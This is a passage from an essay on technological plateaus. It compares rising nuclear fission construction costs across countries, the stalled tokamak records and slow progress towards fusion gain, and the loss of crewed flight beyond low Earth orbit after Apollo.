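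He doubts that safety rules explain much of the increase. EDF wanted larger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, the equipment industry wanted more French components, and the atomic energy commission wanted a fully French design. The commission's aim led to the N4, which had faulty pipework and a troublesome digital control system. France never managed to export it. Demand also fell short of forecasts, so after 1981 the government stretched out the remaining construction to keep its engineers employed.

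The next French reactor, the 1,600 MW Flamanville 3, did worse. EDF began building it in December 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. By 2007, France had not built a reactor for years, and many of the people who knew how had retired.

### The dispute over whether rising costs are inherent

The journal version of Grubler's study, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls France "a case of negative learning by doing". If even France could not make reactors cheaper, rising costs might be a property of the technology. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours nuclear power, calls negative learning an extraordinary claim, because there is little evidence in any other field that people get worse at a task the more they do it. Eash-Gates and colleagues partly answer this objection with the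 idea of "worsening despite doing", in which workers may learn from experience while morale, supervision and supply chains deteriorate for other reasons and cancel the gain.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), two of the institute's researchers and a colleague, tested the claim on more countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the US, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all those ever built, whereas earlier studies had covered about a quarter, nearly all from the US and France. They found much milder increases in several countries and falling costs in some periods, with a continuous fall in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent trend towards higher costs.

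Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to nearly every step. Their main objections were:

- **Interest.** Overnight costs leave out interest, so they hide the cost of long construction, and most reactor programmes had experienced delays.
- **Early reactors.** Some of the falling costs came from American demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s and the turnkey plants that followed. The demonstration plants were often a tenth the size of modern reactors, so their costs tell us little about a 1,000 MW reactor.
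- **French data.** The official French figures omitted €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. With those and the interest EDF reported, the programme cost €106 billion instead of the €73 billion that Lovering and colleagues used.
- **South Korea.** It was the only country in the study with falling costs in the modern era, and its figures came from the utility that built the reactors, without an independent audit.

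The objection about early reactors is persuasive, because a utility choosing a reactor today would not choose a small prototype. The objection about interest is right about what buyers pay, but overnight cost is more useful for finding causes because it separates changes at the construction site from changes in credit markets. Koomey and colleagues also complained that nobody could check the data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but this does not verify the Korean figures.

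Despite the tone of their dispute, Lovering and colleagues and Koomey and colleagues agree that nuclear power has no single learning rate. Koomey and colleagues add that each country's trend depends on its own institutions, laws and technology. The two groups disagree about how much hope to draw from the exception.

### South Korea and China

South Korea skipped the demonstration stage and began with large imported reactors. A single utility designs, builds, owns and operates its nuclear plants. This resembles the French system in its best years, but South Korea kept it for longer. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from weak checks. Japan is a less disputed case, since another study found its costs stable between 1980 and 2011.

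Chinese, Japanese and South Korean companies have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990, though Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently checked costs from all three countries are largely missing. China had 64 operable reactors and 37 more under construction in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. Its nuclear output nearly tripled from 171 TWh in 2015 to 485 TWh in 2025, according to Statistical Review of World Energy figures reported in Forbes BiH's *Kina podigla globalnu proizvodnju nuklearne energije na rekordni nivo*. Over the same period, output in the rest of the world fell by about 44 TWh.

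China's reactors use much the same physics as American ones, and some are the same Westinghouse design that went so badly in Georgia and South Carolina, so physics can't explain why China has done better. Institutions explain a good deal of the difference between countries, but not why nuclear power is still a small part of China's electricity. Its share peaked at 5.0% in 2021 and has fallen since, according to *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, an article in the campaigning magazine The Ecologist. China added 2.5 GW of nuclear capacity in 2025 and about 275 GW of solar in the first eleven months of that year. A gigawatt of solar panels generates only about 15% as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of reactors, but even after adjusting for that, China added about 16 times as much solar.

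Koomey and colleagues explain why solar costs could fall. Builders tried to make reactors cheaper by making them larger, and assembled each one on site. Solar panels are small and identical, and factories cut their cost by making them in huge numbers. A panel maker therefore goes through far more doublings of cumulative output than a reactor builder, and can correct a mistake within weeks. Good institutions can keep reactor costs from rising, but no country has shown with audited figures that they can make those costs fall as solar costs have.

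### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The American boom seems to have been ending before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though people often date its end to that event. When the reactor partly melted in March 1979, releasing little radiation, utilities had not placed an order for months, and 40% of all American cancellations had already happened. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs in the seven countries Lovering and colleagues studied stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s.

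The Three Mile Island accident did greatly increase costs and construction times for many plants that were half-built at the time. The rate at which workers installed materials dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, as regulators demanded more documents and tests. Some plants avoided this, including St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took only six years to build. The accident mostly explains why so many plants already under construction became ruinously expensive, but it explains little of the collapse in orders.

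The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 came ten years after reactor construction starts peaked worldwide and several years after France cut its orders for lack of demand. Its clearest effects were in countries with small programmes. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the government closed the country's reactors.

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 had the largest measurable effect on output, though it did not start the decline. World output had peaked in 2006, and nuclear power's share had been falling for fifteen years. After the accident, Japan shut all its reactors for inspection, and Green counts 18 still in long-term shutdown. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and its last three in 2023. Nuclear output outside China was 369 TWh (14%) lower in 2025 than in 2006. Japan's output fell by about 200 TWh and Germany's by about 160, together nearly all of the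 drop. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, so the accident hastened a decision politicians had made before.

### Restarts, data centres and small reactors

Nuclear output reached a record in 2025, but by Green's figures it was only 40 TWh, or 1.5%, higher than in 2006. Capacity also reached a record in mid-2026, at 375 GW excluding reactors in long shutdowns, though the 411 operating reactors were still 27 fewer than at the 2002 peak. Companies started building eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Three reactors joined the grid that year and seven closed. Chinese and Russian designs made up 94% of construction starts over the past decade, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), so Western manufacturers have had almost no chance to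 learn by building.

Governments want far more nuclear capacity. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that the US should have ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and 400 GW of capacity by 2050, about four times what it has now. The World Nuclear Association says world capacity could reach 1,457 GW by 2050 if governments meet their ambitions. Even tripling world capacity would eventually require companies to build about six times as fast as they do now.

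The newest source of demand is the data centres that train and run AI systems. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In June 2025 Meta signed a similar contract for a reactor in Illinois, and Amazon expanded one for a plant in Pennsylvania. The Illinois and Pennsylvania plants were already running, so those deals mainly keep reactors open and add very little capacity. Owners are working to restart three closed American reactors: the one at Three Mile Island, Palisades in Michigan, and Duane Arnold in Iowa, whose output Google has agreed to buy. Together they have a capacity of about 2.2 GW, or 0.6% of the world's nuclear capacity.

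These contracts might matter more for new plants, because lenders see less risk when a rich customer has promised to buy the electricity for decades. For the reactor in the earlier example that takes twelve years to build, cutting the interest rate from 8% to 5% lowers the cost from 164 to 136. A lower rate doesn't speed up construction, though. The revival would also lose some of its keenest customers if companies cut their spending on AI.

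Small modular reactors are an attempt to copy what worked for solar panels by making reactors in factories and shipping them to the site. A small reactor needs many of the same systems as a large one but sells less electricity, so it starts at a cost disadvantage. Suppose the first one costs 50% more per kilowatt than a large plant. At a learning rate of 10%, the top of the range that Eash-Gates and colleagues found in published estimates, a manufacturer would have to build about 14 to catch up. At 6% it would have to build about 94, and at 1%, the bottom of the range, it would never catch up in practice. The first customers must pay the higher price, and they may refuse. A group of Utah towns cancelled the leading American project in November 2023, after its expected price had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. According to The Ecologist, no small modular reactor started up or began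 construction anywhere in the world in 2025.

### Which plateau, and whether it is ending

Nuclear power's capability never plateaued the way airliner speed did. Reactors grew from 900 to 1,600 MW, and the average one now produces 83.7% of its theoretical maximum output over a year. But in the West, costs stopped falling in about 1970 and have risen since, and nothing about Vogtle or Flamanville 3 suggests they have begun to fall again.

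The deployment plateau is harder to date. Construction peaked in the late 1970s and nuclear's share of electricity peaked in 1996, so by either measure the plateau has lasted more than 25 years and has not ended. Output peaked in 2006, which gives a plateau of only 19 years, and the 1.5% gain over that peak is too small to count as clearly passing it.

Output is the measure most likely to exceed its previous peak soon. Reactors under construction in China have a capacity of about 42 GW, equal to 11% of the world's operating fleet. If older reactors elsewhere stay open, world output should clearly exceed its 2006 level in the 2030s, mostly because of China. But the average reactor is about 33 years old, and the average American one is 44, so closures could offset much of the gain. Nuclear power's share of electricity is much less likely to recover, because the share from renewables is rising.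 The two had similar shares in 2000, and renewables now supply about 34% of world generation (Ritchie and Arriagada 2026, *The world is getting more of its electricity from renewables*).

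## Fusion energy: fast progress until the 1990s, then a wait for larger machines

No fusion plant has ever supplied electricity, whereas fission plants work but became expensive. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Between 1969 and 1995, experimental machines raised the standard measure of progress towards a working reactor about 40,000-fold. Tokamaks, the type of machine that achieved nearly all of that rise, have not beaten their 1995 record.

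### The Lawson criterion and the triple product

The easiest fusion reaction to start joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron carries four fifths of the energy out of the fuel, and a power plant would use that energy to make steam. The helium nucleus carries the other fifth and has an electric charge, so a magnetic field can hold it inside, where it heats the remaining fuel.

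Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million °C or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Physicists measure its temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C.

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out, in a secret report, what a useful fusion reactor would require. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. Below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million °C, the plasma radiates energy faster than the helium nuclei produced by fusion can replace it, however dense the plasma is. Above that temperature, whether fusion can keep the plasma hot depends on how fast heat leaks out. The *energy confinement time* is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes, so a plasma that contains 10 megajoules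 (MJ) and loses 10 megawatts (MW) has a confinement time of one second.

A plasma needs no outside heating if the helium nuclei supply at least as much heat as leaks out. Ignoring radiation, this means

(*n*²/4) × *R* × *E* ≥ 3*nT*/*τ*,

where *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature, *τ* is the confinement time, *E* is the energy of one helium nucleus, and *R* is the reactivity, which measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The left side is the heating and the right side is the leak. Rearranging gives

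*nτ* ≥ 12*T*/(*RE*).

This is the Lawson criterion for *ignition*, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot. Multiplying both sides by *T* gives a condition on the *triple product*, *nTτ*. Between about 10 and 20 keV, the reactivity rises roughly as the square of the temperature, so the required triple product is nearly constant at about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

Physicists often measure progress by the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time, but this number can be misleading. Although density and confinement time can make up for each other, a plasma that is much too hot gains little from extra temperature, and one that is much too cold gains little from extra density.

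### Gain, and why it is not electricity

A reactor can also work below ignition if engineers keep heating the plasma. The gain, *Q*, is the fusion power divided by the external heating power. Ignoring radiation again, *Q* = 1 requires a sixth of the triple product needed for ignition, and *Q* = 10 requires two thirds. Real plasmas need more because they contain impurities and are hot only in the middle. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a tokamak needs a triple product of about 10²¹ to reach *Q* = 1.

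On 31 October 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, produced about 16 MW of fusion power while its operators heated the plasma with about 26 MW. Its gain, the ratio of fusion power to heating power, was about 0.6, which is still the highest of any tokamak.

This *plasma gain* leaves out the electricity that runs the heaters and the losses in turning heat back into electricity. Suppose heating systems turn half of their electricity into heat in the plasma, and turbines turn 40% of the heat into electricity. Each megawatt of heating then uses 2 MW of electricity. The plasma gives off *Q* + 1 MW of heat, *Q* from fusion and 1 from the heating, which the turbines turn into 0.4 × (*Q* + 1) MW of electricity.

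| Plasma gain | Electricity used (MW) | Electricity made (MW) | Left over (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 2 | 0.65 | −1.35 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

On these assumptions, a plant needs a gain of 4 just to run its own heaters, before it powers its magnets, pumps and cooling. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a gain of about 20 or more for magnetic machines, and 100 or more for laser machines, which waste more electricity.

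### From T-3 to TFTR

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets, and an electric current through the plasma, keep the plasma off the walls. Soviet physicists invented it, and their results from the T-3 machine in the late 1960s led other countries to build their own. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) update their list of fusion results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. Laboratories used to calculate the confinement time in different ways, so Wurzel and Hsu convert the figures to one method. Hsu now works for an investment firm, Lowercarbon Capital, but the figures come almost entirely from peer-reviewed papers.

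| Year | Machine | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.02 |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 24 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 120 |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 790 |
| 1998 | JT-60U, Japan | 560 |
| 2021 | JET, Europe | 220 |

From 1969 to 1995 the record doubled every 20 months on average, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. It doubled about every 11 months up to 1978 and about every three and a half years after that, so growth had slowed long before it stopped, as on an S-curve. Even at the slower pace, tokamaks would have reached the level planned for ITER, the international machine now under construction in France, in about 2006.

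The record-holder was the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton. In February 1995 its plasma reached 43 keV, about 500 million °C, well above the best temperature for fusion, but its gain in that experiment was only 0.16. JET had a lower triple product in 1997 but a gain almost four times as high. Japan's JT-60U never used tritium, so it has no measured gain, although its team calculated that an equivalent plasma with tritium would have had a gain above 1.

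TFTR closed in 1997, JT-60U in 2008 and JET at the end of 2023. JET used tritium again in 2021 and 2023 and produced 59 MJ and then 69 MJ of fusion energy, each a record for a single experiment. Its gains were 0.33 and 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu point out that JET's physicists wanted long, steady plasmas of the kind ITER will need and were not trying to break the gain record.

### Larger machines or stronger magnets

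TFTR was hot enough, but it lost its heat too quickly. The projections that Wurzel and Hsu list for two newer tokamaks show how far it fell short:

| Machine | Temperature (keV) | Density (10²⁰ per m³) | Confinement time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR, 1995 | 43 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| ITER, projected | 20 | 1 | 3.7 |
| SPARC, projected | 20 | 4 | 0.77 |

ITER was designed to be large because heat takes longer to leak out of a larger plasma, just as a large pot of soup cools more slowly than a cup. SPARC, which the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, relies on stronger magnets. The plasma pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field strength, so a stronger field allows a denser plasma at the same temperature.

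By one rule of thumb, the triple product of a tokamak rises with its radius to the power 1.3 and with the cube of its magnetic field. Doubling the radius multiplies the triple product by about 2.5 but makes the machine eight times as large in volume, while doubling the field multiplies it by 8 at the same size.

Engineers in the 1990s knew this, but they could not make the magnets. Copper coils waste a lot of power, and the superconductors of the day stopped working in very strong fields. For about twenty years after the records of the 1990s, a better tokamak therefore had to be much larger. Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses newer superconducting tape that works in much stronger fields. SPARC's field is about 12 tesla, compared with about 5 tesla at the centre of ITER's plasma, and its plasma has roughly a fortieth of the volume. The company expects smaller tokamaks to be cheaper as well,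 according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*.

### The 1976 plan and the budgets that followed

Fusion researchers often say that fusion has always been thirty years away because governments never paid for it. Their best evidence is a plan from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the American agency that ran the programme before the Department of Energy (DOE). ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976) sets out five funding paths, which the planners called logics:

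| Path | Demonstration plant running | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort | perhaps never | – |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | 20.1 |

The planners warned that at the pace of the first path "a practical fusion power system might never be built". Going slowly saved no money, because the laboratories cost almost as much to run in years when they built nothing. The second path cost more in total than the fourth and took twelve years longer.

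The planners used the third path as their reference case. It led from TFTR to a machine to test ignition, then to an experimental reactor to produce net electricity, and then to the demonstration plant. The United States built only the first of these, TFTR.

Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a study for Congress's research service, lists what Congress actually appropriated. Converted to 1978 dollars at Rowberg's own rate, the figures compare as follows, in millions:

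| Fiscal year | Path II | Path III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1994 | 689 | 1,030 | 161 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 99 |

Congress initially funded fusion at slightly above the second path's level, then let the budget shrink. From 1978 to 1998 it provided about $4.5 billion, 29% of what the third path called for. Although the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 set ambitious targets of an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant by 2000, funding soon fell short. Three years later, Congress's auditors at GAO reported in *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* that funding was below the level the act envisioned.

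Rowberg links fusion funding to the price of energy. Budgets rose sharply in the 1970s, when Congress worried about oil, and fell as that worry faded. After the Department of Energy (DOE) told Congress in the 1980s that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off, Congress began to treat fusion more as a science than as an energy project. DOE cancelled a planned ignition machine in the early 1990s, and plans for another large tokamak ended when Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third, from $373 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996.

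### Whether the physics was harder than expected

The 1976 planners had allowed for disappointing physics results. Their pessimistic version of the third path delayed the demonstration plant by seven years, from 1998 to 2005. They also listed heat leakage as an open problem, since theory predicted that it would change at temperatures just above those of existing machines.

In the early 1980s experimenters found that heating a tokamak harder made it lose heat faster, so extra power helped much less than they had hoped. In 1982 German physicists found a partial remedy, a state of the plasma that holds heat about twice as well, but more heating still sped up the losses.

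TFTR is the best test, because Congress did pay for it. Rowberg records that Congress expected it to be the first major demonstration of breakeven, a gain of 1. Its best gain, in 1994, was 0.28. JET, a larger, European-funded machine, also fell short of breakeven. Physicists were still unsure of their predictions in the late 1990s, when new American theory about tokamaks raised doubts about ITER's design and helped delay the decision to build it.

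Spending outside the United States also weakens the claim that American budgets were to blame. The United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one, yet their tokamaks reached the same plateau. But Europe and Japan did not build a larger machine in those years either, so their experience cannot show what one would have achieved.

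Even unlimited funding probably would not have produced a demonstration plant by 1998. Designers would have had to choose the ignition machine's size before they understood how badly heating shortened the confinement time, and the machine might have missed its target as TFTR did. The plan's cost estimates were also too low. It budgeted $800 million for the experimental reactor, roughly $3 billion today, and ITER, which will generate no electricity, has already cost several times that.

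Lack of money is still the better explanation for the length of the plateau. Confinement did improve with size, and physicists could predict roughly how large the next tokamak had to be. No government built it, because each further step had become so expensive that a single country would no longer pay for it. In the terms used earlier for AI, this was mainly a stall in resources, since the returns had not stopped.

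### ITER

ITER grew out of a 1985 summit at which Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to work together on fusion. Its goal is to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10. The first full design was so expensive that the partners hesitated, and Congress withdrew the United States in 1998. Rowberg notes that Congress doubted both that the tokamak was the most promising technology and that the other partners would keep their commitments.

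The remaining partners redesigned the machine to cost about half as much, and the United States rejoined in 2003. In 2006, seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed the agreement to build it. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first plasma in 2016.

In 2024 the ITER Organization moved the start of research to 2034 and the first full experiments with deuterium and tritium to 2039. It also added about €5 billion to a cost that already exceeded €20 billion. In 2006, research had also been expected to start in ten years. Some of the delay came from the pandemic and from faulty parts, including misshapen sections of the vacuum vessel and cracked cooling pipes. The ITER agreement also slowed the work, because the members make most of the components at home and ship them to France, where the pieces must fit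 together.

On the present schedule, 44 years will separate TFTR's record from ITER's first chance to show what a larger tokamak can do with tritium.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California meets Lawson's criterion in a different way. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, and X-rays from the can crush a capsule of fuel smaller than a pea. The fuel stays together for only about a ten-billionth of a second, but it is so dense that much of it can fuse in that time. GAO reported in 1979 that Congress was funding this kind of research principally for weapons purposes, and NIF's main job is still to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions.

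NIF opened in 2009, and its managers aimed for ignition by 2012. Computer models had predicted that the laser was powerful enough, but the early shots fell far short. Wurzel and Hsu list the later ones, with gain measured as fusion energy divided by laser energy:

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
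| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.51 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.36 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

The gain rose about eightfold between February and August 2021 because the helium nuclei had begun to heat the surrounding fuel, which then fused and produced more of them. The shot of December 2022 was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it received, and by April 2025 NIF had done this eight times. Physicists achieved this on one laser, whose energy rose by less than a fifth. The physics had been harder than the models predicted, and physicists overcame the difficulty by improving the targets and the shape of the laser pulses over about ten years.

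NIF's laser draws roughly 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, so even the 2025 record shot produced only about 3% as much energy as the laser drew. A laser power plant would probably need a gain of 100, about 24 times the record. It would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF fires at most a few times a day.

### SPARC and other private machines

More than 50 companies are trying to commercialise fusion. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion, about 30% of the total raised by fusion companies, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Its SPARC tokamak is meant to be the first to pass a gain of 1. SPARC's projected triple product is about 6 × 10²¹, eight times TFTR's record and close to ITER's.

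SPARC is also late, though by years rather than decades. The target was 2025 when the company announced the machine. An Interesting Engineering article of May 2026, quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *The Future Always Happens Faster Than You Expect* (2026), gives 2027 as the planned start. At the end of July, the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was about 80% complete and declined to update the date. Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, that only one machine had achieved net fusion energy (NIF).

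Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to follow SPARC with a power plant in Virginia called ARC. The company expects ARC to turn 1,100 MW of fusion power into 400 MW of net electricity, or about 36%, in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Its evidence is five peer-reviewed papers based on simulations, and the company acknowledges that SPARC has to settle some of the physics first.

Most other companies have chosen designs with much weaker results so far, because they expect their machines to be cheaper or easier to maintain. In Wurzel and Hsu's list, the best triple product from Britain's Tokamak Energy is about 125 times lower than TFTR's. The best from Zap Energy, which squeezes a plasma by running an electric current through it, is about 660 times lower, and the best from TAE Technologies, which spins a cigar-shaped plasma, is about 3,400 times lower.

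The Canadian company General Fusion tried to heat a plasma by crushing it with explosives. The density rose, but the temperature increased only from 600 to 629 electronvolts, because the heat leaked out faster than the walls closed in. These designs may still work, but their builders have yet to make most of the progress that tokamaks made between 1974 and 1995.

### Which parts of the plateau have ended

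JET set the record for fusion gain, 0.63, in October 1997. NIF narrowly beat it with 0.69 in August 2021 and clearly beat it in December 2022. Measured to the later date, the plateau lasted 25 years and five weeks, so it barely counts as lasting under the 25-year convention. In 2021, JET also beat its own 1997 record for fusion energy in a single experiment.

The tokamak plateau has not ended. The record triple product has not risen for 31 years, and the record gain has not risen for 29. NIF's success does little to change this because its methods do not carry over to tokamaks. Tokamaks can now hold a plasma far longer than before (22 minutes in a French machine in February 2025), but at temperatures and densities well short of what a reactor needs.

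Fusion has no earlier peak in deployment or cost to pass, since nobody has yet sold fusion electricity. If SPARC starts in 2027 and soon passes a gain of 1, a machine smaller than JET will have ended a plateau in tokamak gain that lasted about thirty years. The smaller size is possible because magnet makers found a better superconductor while governments were still building ITER, a larger tokamak.

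## Crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit: a capability that lost its funding

Fusion has yet to supply any electricity, but flights to the Moon worked almost every time NASA tried them. Its Apollo programme sent nine crews there between December 1968 and December 1972, and nobody went again until April 2026. In between, every astronaut stayed in low Earth orbit, within about 2,000 km of the ground. The International Space Station (ISS) orbits at about 400 km, roughly a thousandth of the distance to the Moon.

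### From Apollo 8 to Apollo 17

Apollo 8 carried three men around the Moon ten times at Christmas 1968. Apollo 10 rehearsed a landing the following May, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Five more crews landed by the end of 1972. The only other crew, on Apollo 13, flew around the Moon without landing because an oxygen tank had exploded. In all, 24 people flew to the Moon, three of them twice, and 12 walked on it.

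Returns from the Apollo landings, in the sense used earlier for AI, were still rising when the resources ran out. Apollo 11's crew spent about two and a half hours outside and brought back 22 kg of rock and soil. Apollo 17's crew spent 22 hours outside, drove 36 km in an electric car and brought back 110 kg.

### The budget peaked three years before the first landing

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)*. The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, puts the 2025 share at about 0.35%.

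| Fiscal year | NASA's spending (billions of dollars) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.3 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 24.9 | 0.35% |

In fiscal 1969, which ended on 30 June, sixteen days before Apollo 11 took off, NASA spent 28% less than in its peak year, or more than a third less after inflation. Some of the fall was to be expected, because NASA had finished building its launch pads, test stands and factories. But Congress and President Johnson were also paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and no project of similar size was replacing Apollo. In August 1968, before any astronaut had flown in an Apollo spacecraft, James Webb, who ran NASA, capped production of the Saturn V Moon rocket at the 15 already on order.

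NASA's share of federal spending fell further than its budget did. Its 1966 budget would be worth about $59 billion at 2025 prices, and it now gets a little over 40% of that. The rest of the fall in its share comes from growth in the federal budget, which is about five times as large as in 1966 after inflation. NASA spent much of its remaining money on crewed flights closer to Earth. The Space Shuttle, a reusable spaceplane that could not leave low Earth orbit, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and cost roughly as much as Apollo after inflation. It later flew to the ISS.

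### The Moon base and Mars landing that Nixon turned down

In 1969 Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V, proposed sending twelve astronauts to Mars in two ships. The ships would leave in November 1981 and use nuclear rocket engines, which engineers were already testing on the ground in Nevada. That September a group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew recommended a space station, a Moon base and a reusable shuttle, with a Mars landing as the long-term goal. The faster versions of the group's plan would have roughly doubled NASA's budget.

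President Nixon answered in March 1970 that space would have to compete with other national priorities. By then NASA had dropped one Moon landing, and in September it dropped two more. Cancelling those two saved only about $40 million that year, because the government had already paid for most of the hardware. Two unused Saturn Vs became museum exhibits. Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972, and a year later the government ended work on the nuclear engine. The Shuttle was the only part of the plan to survive the 1970s, though NASA also launched a small station, Skylab, on a leftover Saturn V and used it in 1973 and 1974.

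### What NASA lost when the production lines closed

About 400,000 people worked on NASA's programmes at the peak in the mid-1960s, most of them for contractors. By 1970 the number had fallen by more than half. The drawings of the Saturn V survive on microfilm, despite a popular story that NASA lost them, but they record only part of what the workers knew. When young NASA engineers took apart one of the rocket's F-1 engines in about 2013, they found that the original welders and machinists had adjusted each engine by hand and left many of the changes off the drawings.

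Orion's heat shield shows how hard it can be to repeat old work. The capsule, which now carries astronauts to the Moon, uses a version of the Apollo shield's material. NASA and its contractors had to learn to make it again because some of the original ingredients were no longer sold. Apollo technicians had filled hundreds of thousands of small cells with the material by hand, but for Orion's uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, the builders used large blocks. The shield lost material in more than 100 places because gas built up inside the blocks and cracked them. Finding the cause helped delay the next flight.

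NASA also had to reopen a production line to make engines for its new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). Each SLS uses four RS-25 engines, which were designed for the Shuttle. The Shuttle reused its engines, but the SLS drops them in the ocean, so the engines left over from the Shuttle are enough for only four flights. The contract to restart production runs from 2015 to 2029 and is worth $3.6 billion, according to NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2024). It covers 24 engines at about $150 million each, including the cost of the restart, or $600 million per launch.

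Experienced people were harder to replace than machines. Flying's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans’ Return to Moon* reports that the inspector general partly blamed an inexperienced workforce for delays to a new SLS upper stage, which Boeing was building in the New Orleans factory where it had built the Saturn V's first stage. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman now argues for frequent flights so that "your skills do not atrophy", as Inverse's *Artemis 2028 Moon Landing Is On Track* (2026) quotes him. In October the agency said it had designed, built and tested a fuel-line part itself in five months, for about a tenth of an outside supplier's estimate. NASA (2026) describes this as part of "rebuilding our core competencies".

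Lost skills probably explain only part of the delay. Apollo took seven and a half years to go from President Kennedy's announcement to a crew in lunar orbit, while Orion took almost twenty from its first contract to a crewed flight around the Moon. But Apollo cost roughly $250 billion at 2020 prices over about 13 years, and Artemis, the present Moon programme, cost about $93 billion over 14, so Apollo had around three times as much money each year. Nobody has worked out how much faster Artemis would have gone if the Saturn factories had stayed open.

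### Two cancelled returns and a third that flew

In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, President George H. W. Bush proposed going back to the Moon and then on to Mars. NASA produced a plan costing about $500 billion over two to three decades. Congress refused to pay for it, and the proposal, called the Space Exploration Initiative, ended within a few years without producing a spacecraft.

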